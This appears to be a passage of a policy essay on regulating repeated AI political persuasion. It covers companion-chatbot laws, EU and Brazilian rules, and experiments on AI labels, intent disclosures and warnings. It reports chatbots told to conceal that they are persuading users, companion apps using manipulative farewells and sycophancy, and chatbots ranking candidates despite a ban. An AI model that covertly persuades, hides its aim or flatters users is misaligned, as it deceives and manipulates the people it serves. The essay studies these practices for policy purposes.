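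Advertisements and phone calls also have a clear beginning and end. A chat can start with a recipe, turn to food prices and finish with the government's record on inflation, and the user may leave it open and return the next day. One conversation may include two factual claims about a policy and another forty. Counting conversations would give both the same weight, and someone would first have to decide which conversations were political.

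The phone rule largely avoids that last problem because it covers every non-commercial call. The same limit of three applies to a church's recorded sermon and a party's recorded appeal, so nobody has to decide whether a message about abortion is religious or political. A limit on all unprompted messages from an agent could likewise cover political and identity topics without anyone reading the messages. But it would also restrict reminders to take medicine, unless the law made an exception like the one for health calls.

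The debt-collection rule's week-long pause after a conversation could also be useful. After discussing a candidate, an agent could avoid the subject for a fixed period unless the user brought it up. Opt-outs may transfer best, because an agent with a memory can store a request never to raise the election again and follow it on every device, and nobody has to set a numerical limit. But opt-outs protect only people who notice the persuasion and dislike it. A user who enjoys having her AI companion agree with her every night has no reason to ask it to stop.

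## Chatbot laws with reminders, time triggers and memory limits

Several governments regulate companion chatbots, and a few of their laws impose duties tied to a set number of hours. Lawmakers wrote these laws to protect children and to prevent suicide and emotional dependence, not to limit political argument. No jurisdiction appears to cap how often a chatbot may try to persuade an adult about politics. But some of these laws restrict things that would help an agent persuade someone over many conversations, especially its memory of what that person has told it.

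| Law | Users it protects | Time trigger | Duty | Fine or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Article 47 | Everyone | Every 3 hours | Repeat that the user isn't talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| New York's S9051B | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | After 12 hours, or in a new session | Stop using personal matters the user has mentioned | Up to $25,000 per violation |
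| China's interim measures | Everyone | Every 2 hours | Remind the user to watch the time | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

### Reminders in New York and California

New York's Article 47 has been in force since November 2025. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). When an interaction begins, the operator of an AI companion must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. It must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

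The law defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A campaign chatbot that remembers a voter's objections and argues with her every night would not qualify if it never asks how she feels. The law also excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This may exempt general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, even though many people use them for company.

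California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI and add reminders every three hours. Users injured by a violation can sue the operator. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a law that requires developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

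A three-hour trigger would almost never affect the kind of persuasion that researchers have measured. The conversations in those experiments lasted roughly six to 14 minutes, and the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day. An agent could argue with someone for 14 minutes every evening for a year, or 85 hours, without having to give a three-hour reminder. A New Yorker would see the opening notice up to 365 times, but she would learn only that the agent isn't human, which she probably knew already. Article 47 also doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether a short pause restarts the three-hour count.

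An older California statute, in force since July 2019, forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and influence their vote. The statute protects adults as well as children, but it doesn't limit how often a campaign's bot can argue with the same voter if the campaign discloses that it is a bot.

### What twelve states require

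Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force. The other nine take effect in 2027 in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

All twelve laws require identity disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some require the disclosure only at the start, while others also require it during long conversations. Washington's law also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, adult or child. Nothing in Tobey and colleagues' comparison suggests that any state requires intent disclosure, so an agent that admits to being an AI apparently needn't say that it is arguing for a candidate or who instructed it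 to.

Most of the laws cover only chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, which could include one run by a campaign. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or other narrow functions, so coverage would depend largely on how a court read the exemptions.

Ten of the twelve laws add duties towards minors. Companies must generally take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from manipulating a minor's emotions or rewarding them for staying longer. Connecticut bars companies from offering a minor a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. These duties could limit attachment that might make young users easier to persuade. Most of the duties apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know,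 that the user is a minor, although Colorado and Georgia also require some companies to estimate users' ages.

### New York's limits on opinions and memory

New York and Rhode Island were the two states without special duties towards minors, but New York has since passed one of the strictest laws in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a new Article 48, which lists twelve "unsafe" features. Most concern companionship, sex or self-harm. Two would also hinder an agent trying to persuade a user of a political view over several weeks.

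The new law covers far more systems than Article 47. It applies to any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A system sold only for customer service or research is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT and Claude appear to be covered because they will discuss almost anything. A campaign's chatbot also appears to be covered.

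It also affects adults. An operator may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method. Until the attorney general's detailed rules on age checks take effect, the operator can rely on a user's statement that she is a minor, but not on a statement that she is an adult. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous. An adult who skips the check gets the same restricted version as a child, so someone worried about her own susceptibility could skip it deliberately.

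One provision bars outputs "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if the user asks for them. If a 17-year-old asks her agent how it would vote on a rent control measure, the agent can't say it would vote yes or plead with her to think of the families who will lose their homes. It can still tell her that rent control protects tenants and give her dozens of supporting facts.

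The provision therefore restricts how an agent presents an argument, not which side it takes. In the debating experiments, persuasion depended largely on the number of factual claims, which the law does not restrict. A campaign could also have its chatbot present every view as the candidate's instead of its own. The provision would probably matter more for a companion chatbot if users give its opinions as much weight as a friend's, but nobody has measured how much weight they give them.

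The memory provision covers information about a user's health or well-being and other "matters personal to the user". An agent may not use such information if the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. Suppose the same girl says at eight on Monday evening that her family is afraid of eviction. If she keeps the session open, the agent may refer to this until eight on Tuesday morning. If she ends the session at nine on Monday evening and starts another at ten, the agent may no longer use what she said, although the company may still store it.

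Together, these provisions come close to a limit on sustained persuasion. An agent that obeys them can't use a fear the girl confided on Monday to choose its argument on Thursday, and it can't present itself as a friend with convictions of its own. She may also lose interest sooner, because an agent that can't build on earlier conversations is more likely to repeat itself.

How much the memory limits restrict repeated persuasion depends on what counts as personal. A family's fear of eviction surely does, but the law doesn't specify whether a user's opinion of rent control does, or her objection that it reduces the supply of housing. If these count, the agent has to start every political conversation from the beginning instead of resuming the argument where it stopped. The provision also covers only what the agent learned from the user, so a campaign could apparently still use facts about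 her from a voter file. The agent may also argue for rent control every day, because the law doesn't limit the number of conversations.

The memory limit might prevent only a little persuasion, even where it applies. In the UK experiments, information about the user made a single conversation only slightly more persuasive, though nobody has tested the effect of what a user confides over a year.

New York's list also includes a ban on flattery and sycophancy, which better fits the companion that agrees every evening with its user's complaints about a religious minority. Such a companion may never state an opinion of its own or need to remember yesterday's complaint. But the law doesn't define sycophancy, so a company would have to decide when sympathy becomes sycophancy.

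Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a court counted every forbidden reply as a separate violation, 100 replies could cost an operator $2.5 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to award damages, take the operator's profits from a violation, and order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. New York's legislature often amends a law soon after the governor signs it, so some of the wording may still change.

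### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. They don't apply to customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research unless these involve sustained emotional interaction. They wouldn't cover an ordinary assistant that argued about politics every day without trying to form a bond.

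Lawyers disagree about who must receive the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) treats it as required only when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. In a complete translation by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 requires a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI when a user shows signs of dependence. A separate sentence requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, without that condition. 钟's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, also describes the reminder as applying to continuous use in general. The reminder therefore probably applies to all users. Like New York's, it would not affect a 14-minute conversation each evening.

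The rules on conduct are more relevant to persuasion. Companies may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. They also may not pander to users to the point of encouraging dependence and damaging users' real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. This rule would outlaw the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular companion apps, and it protects adults as well as children.

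China also controls the political content of these conversations. A companion may not produce material that incites subversion or separatism, spreads extremism or goes against "socialist core values". These rules restrict which views a companion may argue for, but not how often. A companion could defend government policy to the same user every night without breaking them, as long as it didn't manipulate her. A law like this therefore offers little protection against an AI pushing a whole population towards the government's own view.

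The fines are small, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan only if the company endangers someone's life or health and harm results. *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026) reports that two large platforms, Doubao and Qwen, withdrew their custom agents on the day the measures took effect. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the withdrawals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can create a lasting emotional interaction. A rule aimed at companion chatbots thus led general assistants to remove a feature that many people may have used for purposes other than companionship.

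### European rules on manipulation and political advertising

The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, and that Italy's data protection authority has fined the maker of Replika €5 million. For now, an agent that argues about politics must follow more general rules.

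Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

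An agent that falsely tells a tenant she will lose her flat by Christmas unless she votes yes might meet most of these conditions. It is doubtful whether it meets the harm condition, because Article 5 doesn't specify whether a changed vote is a significant harm to anyone. An agent that gives her accurate evidence for one side every night is very unlikely to break the rule, however much it changes her opinion. Article 5 separately forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't mention loneliness, which may be the vulnerability that matters most with a companion chatbot.

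Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required anyone who develops a chatbot, or markets one under their own name, to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The article doesn't require reminders or disclosure that the agent favours a party. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

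The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. A campaign chatbot would therefore be subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but none of the duties limits how often it may talk to one voter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until as late as December 2027.

Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, is the most likely to apply to a campaign chatbot. It took full effect in October 2025 and covers messages published or delivered "by any means" on behalf of a party or candidate, including through a campaign's own staff. It also covers anyone else's messages if they are designed to influence a vote or a piece of legislation. The regulation doesn't mention chatbots, but it seems to cover a party's chatbot that urges people to vote for the party.

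A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one, names its sponsor and says whether it was targeted. For a chatbot, such a label would come close to intent disclosure. The regulation might also limit a chatbot's memory. A campaign may use people's personal data to target political advertising at them online only if they have explicitly consented to that use. Even then, it may not profile them using sensitive data such as their health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions. A chatbot that remembered a voter's religion and chose its arguments to suit it would arguably break this rule.

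EU law may already restrict how a campaign's agent uses what an adult has told it, depending on how courts interpret it. This restriction would have no 12-hour grace period and would still apply after the voter proved her age, unlike New York's. But a court might decide that tailoring a reply within a conversation isn't targeting, because the drafters were thinking of advertisements sent to selected groups. Fines can reach 6% of the annual income, budget or turnover of the sponsor or advertising company.

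The regulation is much less useful outside campaigns. An assistant probably isn't advertising when it gives a voter an unpaid opinion she asked for. A companion chatbot that gradually starts agreeing with its user probably isn't either, since nobody designed it to influence a vote. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to favour a party might be covered, but the regulation would then require the company to label messages it was trying to hide.

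### Brazil's ban and a Canadian proposal

Brazil has the strictest rule on what chatbots may tell adults about elections. Under the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), AI providers may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even if a user asks. Their systems also may not express electoral preferences, or favour or disfavour anyone in an election, even indirectly. According to MundoCoop, an earlier rule forbids campaigns from using chatbots to simulate conversations with the candidate.

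This is a ban rather than a cap, because even one recommendation is unlawful. It is narrower than a limit on political persuasion, since an agent could apparently argue about abortion with the same person every day as long as it didn't favour a candidate or party. But it would stop an agent from honestly answering a voter who asked just once which candidate best matched her views.

The rule did not immediately stop chatbots from recommending candidates. *Chatbots at the ballot box* (AFP, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked candidates when journalists asked for the best ones weeks after the court adopted the rule. In August, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) described a study by the campaign group Eko in which chatbots were still suggesting candidates. The resolution sets no specific penalty for breaking the ban. A Brazilian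 election lawyer told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but its size isn't fixed in advance and a company could contest it.

*Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief by Lin for the Montreal research institute Mila, proposes regulating campaign chatbots through Canada's rules on election spending. Lin points out that election advertising must name whoever authorised it, but online content counts as advertising only if someone pays to place it, or normally would. A party doesn't pay for placement when it puts a persuasive chatbot on its own website, so the chatbot needn't name whoever authorised it.

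Lin would count a chatbot as advertising when a campaign pays another website to host it, pays a platform to promote it, or pays an intermediary for each conversation. Elections Canada, which administers federal elections, could make this change by issuing new guidance. A chatbot on a party's own site would still not be advertising, but the costs of building and running it would count towards the party's spending limit, as the costs of other web content already do. Lin also proposes legislation that would require every partisan chatbot to state, year-round, that it is an AI and who sponsors it. In the regulated periods before and during elections, sponsors would also have to keep a written record of what they had told the chatbot to promote or oppose, and show it to the authorities on request.

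That record would help enforce intent disclosure, since an investigator could compare a chatbot's stated aim with its instructions. The exemptions for news organisations, academic research and voters' own use also seem sensible. But Lin bases the case on experiments with single conversations. In one, a chat of six to ten minutes during the 2025 Canadian election led one in 11 voters to switch their stated preference to Mark Carney. The proposal accordingly sets no limit on how many conversations one voter may have.

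A spending limit would be a weak substitute for a limit on the number of conversations with each person. Suppose a campaign may spend $100,000 on its chatbot and each conversation costs five cents. It could pay for two million conversations, or 20 with every voter in a constituency of 100,000. If it talked only to the 5,000 voters it thought most likely to change their minds, it could have 400 conversations with each of them, more than one a day for a year.

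## Which disclosures weaken a persuasive chatbot

Most chatbot laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. Very few require it to disclose that it is trying to persuade the user, though recent experiments suggest that this disclosure is more useful.

A notice can change how people judge a message only if it adds to what they know. Readers who see the word "advertisement" on a glowing restaurant review learn that the restaurant paid for the praise, and they take it less seriously. The same word on a television commercial for a car would make no difference, because viewers already know it is an advertisement.

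In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model to explain how people respond to persuasion. In their model, people learn over the years how others try to influence them, for example with compliments from a salesman or an offer that ends at midnight. When they recognise an attempt, they consider what the persuader wants, look for weaknesses in the argument and decide how to respond. They may still be persuaded, as when a smoker sees exactly what her doctor is trying to do and quits anyway. If the model is right, a notice about an AI agent should matter most when it reveals an aim that the user hadn't recognised.

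### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in late July 2026, days before the EU's identity disclosure rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which AI had been relatively persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also reused those experiments' most effective instructions, under which the chatbot relied on facts and evidence and concealed its aim. All participants knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

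One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner above and below the messages throughout. The third group's card had the same badge, but it also stated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that it had been told not to admit that it was trying to persuade anyone.

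Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the statement of intent. These figures compare support before and after the chat, and every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the individual figures. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. The statement of intent reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, although their statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average.

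The label failed largely because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98 to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label recalled it, so they had not overlooked it.

But labels can fail even when they give readers new information. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote the argument, so the AI label was news to many people, and 94.6% of those who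 saw it believed it. Yet the argument persuaded them as much as it persuaded readers without a label, to within about two points, so people apparently don't discount an argument merely because an AI wrote it.

An AI agent may still be more persuasive when it passes as a person. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was a human, such as a journalist. The chatbot also seemed more neutral to people who thought it was human. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have removed the most suspicious participants and exaggerated the difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language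 models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used a very similar design with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference.

Telling voters that an agent is an AI is most worthwhile where they could easily mistake it for a volunteer, as in a text message from a campaign. The disclosure has almost no effect on persuasion in an app that everybody knows is a chatbot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who were told the chatbot's aim stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 on average compared with 3.0). They thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not detectably angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign that disclosed its aim would therefore lose half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation,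 so campaigns have a reason to word their notices as mildly as the law allows.

It is hard to tell which part of the notice made the chatbot less persuasive, because people learned its aim, side, method and orders to conceal that aim all at once. The orders may have mattered a great deal, since people have good reason to distrust a campaign that tells its chatbot to hide something. A campaign that had to disclose its aim by law would have little reason to give such orders, so its notice would be less alarming and perhaps less effective. But everyone in the experiment already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot. The same notice might surprise people more, and have more effect, if it were about an assistant they thought was neutral.

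### General warnings and warnings of bias

A vaguer notice may work about as well as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views on housing or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read a four-sentence warning that AI models make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In the second of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take.

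In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings about bias in a chatbot that defended mainstream economics. They asked 2,144 Americans about six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each person then discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the discussion, some people read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A further group also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

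| Notice before the conversation | Experiment | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI can have motives, and people can prompt it to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| AI may be biased despite its makers' efforts | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| This AI leans towards the party you oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, with the company head's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |

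Warnings that named the chatbot's side were not detectably more effective than general ones. In the experiment that tested both, the general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the one naming the side reduced it by 3.5. People could presumably tell which side the chatbot was on from its first reply, but they might not have considered that someone had chosen that side for it.

Orchinik and Rand report that all their warnings together reduced opinion change by 48%, but that figure depends on how the effects are averaged. When they averaged the effects in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so this is a reduction of about a quarter. The results differ because the two calculations weight the topics differently, and opinions moved much further on some topics than on others.

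The second notice in the table was also general, but it had no detectable effect. It described bias as a defect that developers try to remove, while Orchinik and Rand's warning suggested that somebody might want to persuade the reader. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this difference in effect, although the two studies also differed in their topics and in how they measured opinion. If that explanation is right, the common notice below chat windows that AI can make mistakes offers little protection against persuasion.

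A warning can also keep people from giving up a false belief. Among people who had strongly held an economic misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no notice abandoned it completely after talking with ChatGPT, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the latter group wrote more and argued back more. The warning also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning did not detectably lower it.

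Telling people that a chatbot aims to persuade them may weaken its effect less than accusing it of partisanship. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. Disclosing intent might therefore weaken political persuasion more than it weakens factual correction, which is what a regulator would want, but no single experiment has compared the two.

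Warnings may do less against hidden persuasion, because the user has no open argument to resist. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a Cornell University study in which people answered survey questions on subjects such as the death penalty while an AI suggested text that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side even if they didn't use the suggestions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said they had warned people about the bias before and after, and that "nothing helped".

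Lessons about AI are an alternative to notices. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some people play a game in which they acted as a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between answers, while others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered people towards a featured hotel. The agent's odds of success were 42% lower after the game than after the video, but with only 274 participants the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. None of the tasks was political. Needing only one lesson would be a great advantage over a daily notice if the protection lasted, but the study tested people immediately afterwards.

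### When users see the same notice every day

In the political experiments, each person saw a notice before a single conversation. Someone who talks with an agent every evening would see the notice hundreds of times a year, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people may get used to it.

Even if a notice worked equally well in every conversation, a campaign that can talk to voters as often as it likes could make up for much of the influence it loses by disclosing. Suppose that a conversation moves opinion by 12.6 points without a notice and by 6.3 with one, and that 40% of any change survives for a month. By the formula used earlier for repeated conversations, monthly conversations with a notice would level off at 10.5 points (6.3 / 0.6), which is less than the effect of one conversation without it. If the conversations were weekly, the third would bring the total to about 15.5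 points, which is more than that effect. A real campaign would probably need more than three, because later conversations are likely to add less.

Researchers who study security warnings have found that people pay less attention to frequent or vague ones. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool designed to avoid this problem by commenting on particular replies. A second AI model, by default from a different company, checks each reply for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and overconfidence. If it finds one, the user can open a short explanation and see the passage concerned.

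Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the tool for two weeks. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to observable changes in their behaviour. One participant did report writing less emotionally after noticing how often the chatbot's replies were flattering. The study was small and didn't focus on political persuasion, but it suggests that repeated notices can inform people without changing their behaviour. The casino messages described earlier had a similar weakness, since about 99% of the sessions continued.

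A notice that interrupts the conversation is harder to ignore, but it also burdens users. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of making a chatbot more effortful to use, such as hiding each reply again after 15 seconds. All six made short writing tasks slower and more laborious for the 24 participants. Chen and Gero also cite earlier research on social media, in which interruptions reduced mindless scrolling but annoyed people. An agent that blocked the screen every evening to announce its aim would probably drive some users away. Regulators might welcome that for a campaign's chatbot but not for an assistant that people need for their work.

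Showing the notice only when the agent argues for a side would make it more informative, and most users would rarely see it because few conversations touch on politics. But a rule about repetition is meant to protect the people who argue about politics every night, and they would still see the notice each time.

### The dispute over reminders

Some states require repeated reminders, but only that the agent isn't human. In February 2026, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper that such reminders may fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which people who were attached to a chatbot already knew it wasn't human. Knowing this may even encourage attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip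 about them, and confiding tends to strengthen a bond.

They also fear that reminders could distress isolated users. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. A reminder might deepen that sadness in someone who has nobody else. In the worst case, a user might want to die to join the chatbot, as Jaswant Singh Chail hoped to be united with his Replika companion in death.

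The first part of this argument is the stronger. It matches the finding that an AI label changes nothing for people who already know they are talking to an AI, and it suggests that a reminder every three hours would rarely weaken an attachment that an agent could use to persuade. In a passage quoted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), the two researchers write that there is "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment, and that some evidence suggests they "could be ineffective". But the studies they cite show that people become attached to chatbots they know are artificial; they don't show what happens when an app keeps reminding them. The warning about distress is based mostly on how people feel about having an artificial companion, not on trials comparing users who did and didn't get reminders. That warning is a good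 reason to run such trials carefully, but not yet a reason to abandon reminders.

Defenders of reminders can reply that the timing and wording can be adjusted, and the two researchers largely agree. Campos-Castillo told Higley that the aim should be to protect vulnerable users without taking away the benefits that some get from a chatbot. Reminders might do less harm in less emotional conversations, and Laestadius wants research into when to pause them. A rule that sets a fixed interval leaves little room for such adjustments. A reminder due at the third hour appears even if a widow is describing her husband's last days. A law could let the agent wait for a calmer moment, but then the company's software would have to decide which moments are calm, and inspectors would find it harder to check compliance.

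A notice about political persuasion would avoid some of this difficulty, because it would appear during an argument about a ballot measure and concern the agent's aim rather than its lack of feelings. It could still hurt someone who regarded the agent as a friend, since some participants in Yun and colleagues' study became disenchanted. That hurt may be justified if it comes from learning that a trusted companion is working for a candidate, and users would be better off learning this on the first day than after a month.

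### Aims that nobody can state or nobody admits

Intent disclosure works best for a campaign's chatbot. The campaign wants votes and has written instructions for getting them, so it can state its aim in a sentence. Disclosure works much less well for a companion chatbot that only comes to agree with its user over time, since a notice that the companion is trying to change her opinion would be false.

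A companion chatbot could carry a general warning like Orchinik and Rand's, because the warning doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But their chatbot argued against anyone who clearly leaned to one side, and the warning may have helped those people resist a claim they already disliked. A user whose companion agrees with her has no such claim to resist. Rathje and colleagues also found that people see agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so she may assume that a warning about one-sided AI applies to other people's chatbots.

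Disclosing the companion's behavior might be better than disclosing its aims. If tests showed that it sided with users in nine out of ten political conversations, a notice could give that figure without the company having to admit to any aim. Elangovan and colleagues' tool does something similar for individual replies by flagging flattery. It is not known whether such a notice would make users less certain of their views.

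Even when a chatbot has an aim to disclose, the user relies on the deployer to describe it truthfully. A campaign could announce that its chatbot "helps voters understand Measure 12" when its instructions are to win votes for the measure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Publishing the exact instructions, as they did in their experiment, makes it harder to describe the aim misleadingly, but a company can also train a model to favour one side. The instructions would then contain nothing about politics, and a user who read them might trust the chatbot more than if she had seen no disclosure.

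## Arguments for and against limiting conversations that adults choose

A cap needs a stronger justification than a disclosure because it prevents the user from continuing to talk, especially when the user is an adult who started the conversation and wants it to continue.

### The case for limits

Supporters of limits can argue that if an AI agent can out-argue champion debaters, an ordinary voter has little chance against it. Barthold (2026), who works for the think tank TechFreedom, rejects this kind of reasoning in *AI and the First Amendment*, writing that we protect speech "precisely because it is powerful" and that the state may not treat citizens as too gullible to encounter ideas it dislikes. A brilliant economist's book also outmatches most of its readers, and nobody proposes limiting how much people may read such books.

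Supporters of limits can make their case without calling anyone gullible. The AI in the debating experiments seems to have won because it made so many claims, and nobody can check dozens of claims during a short chat. This is a good reason to slow the agent down or make it give sources, but a poor reason to stop a user from coming back the next day, since she can look things up in between.

A second argument for limits is that dependence weakens consent. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, point out that some users feel they have lost a friend when a software update changes their companion's personality. Someone that attached may not be choosing freely when she opens the app each evening or takes the companion's advice about an election.

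Opponents can answer that adults often make choices inside dependent relationships, including those with spouses and churches. Strong dependence on chatbots also seems uncommon, so a general cap would restrict many people to protect a few. Courts can instead restrict individuals based on evidence about them. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks. He had allegedly used it to harass his former girlfriend while the chatbot fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

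The law also has an old remedy for influence within a relationship of trust. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it her property. An English court held that the head of the sisterhood had so much influence over her that the gifts were suspect, and that she could have reclaimed what remained if she hadn't waited so long. The court could review the gifts without limiting how often the two women talked.

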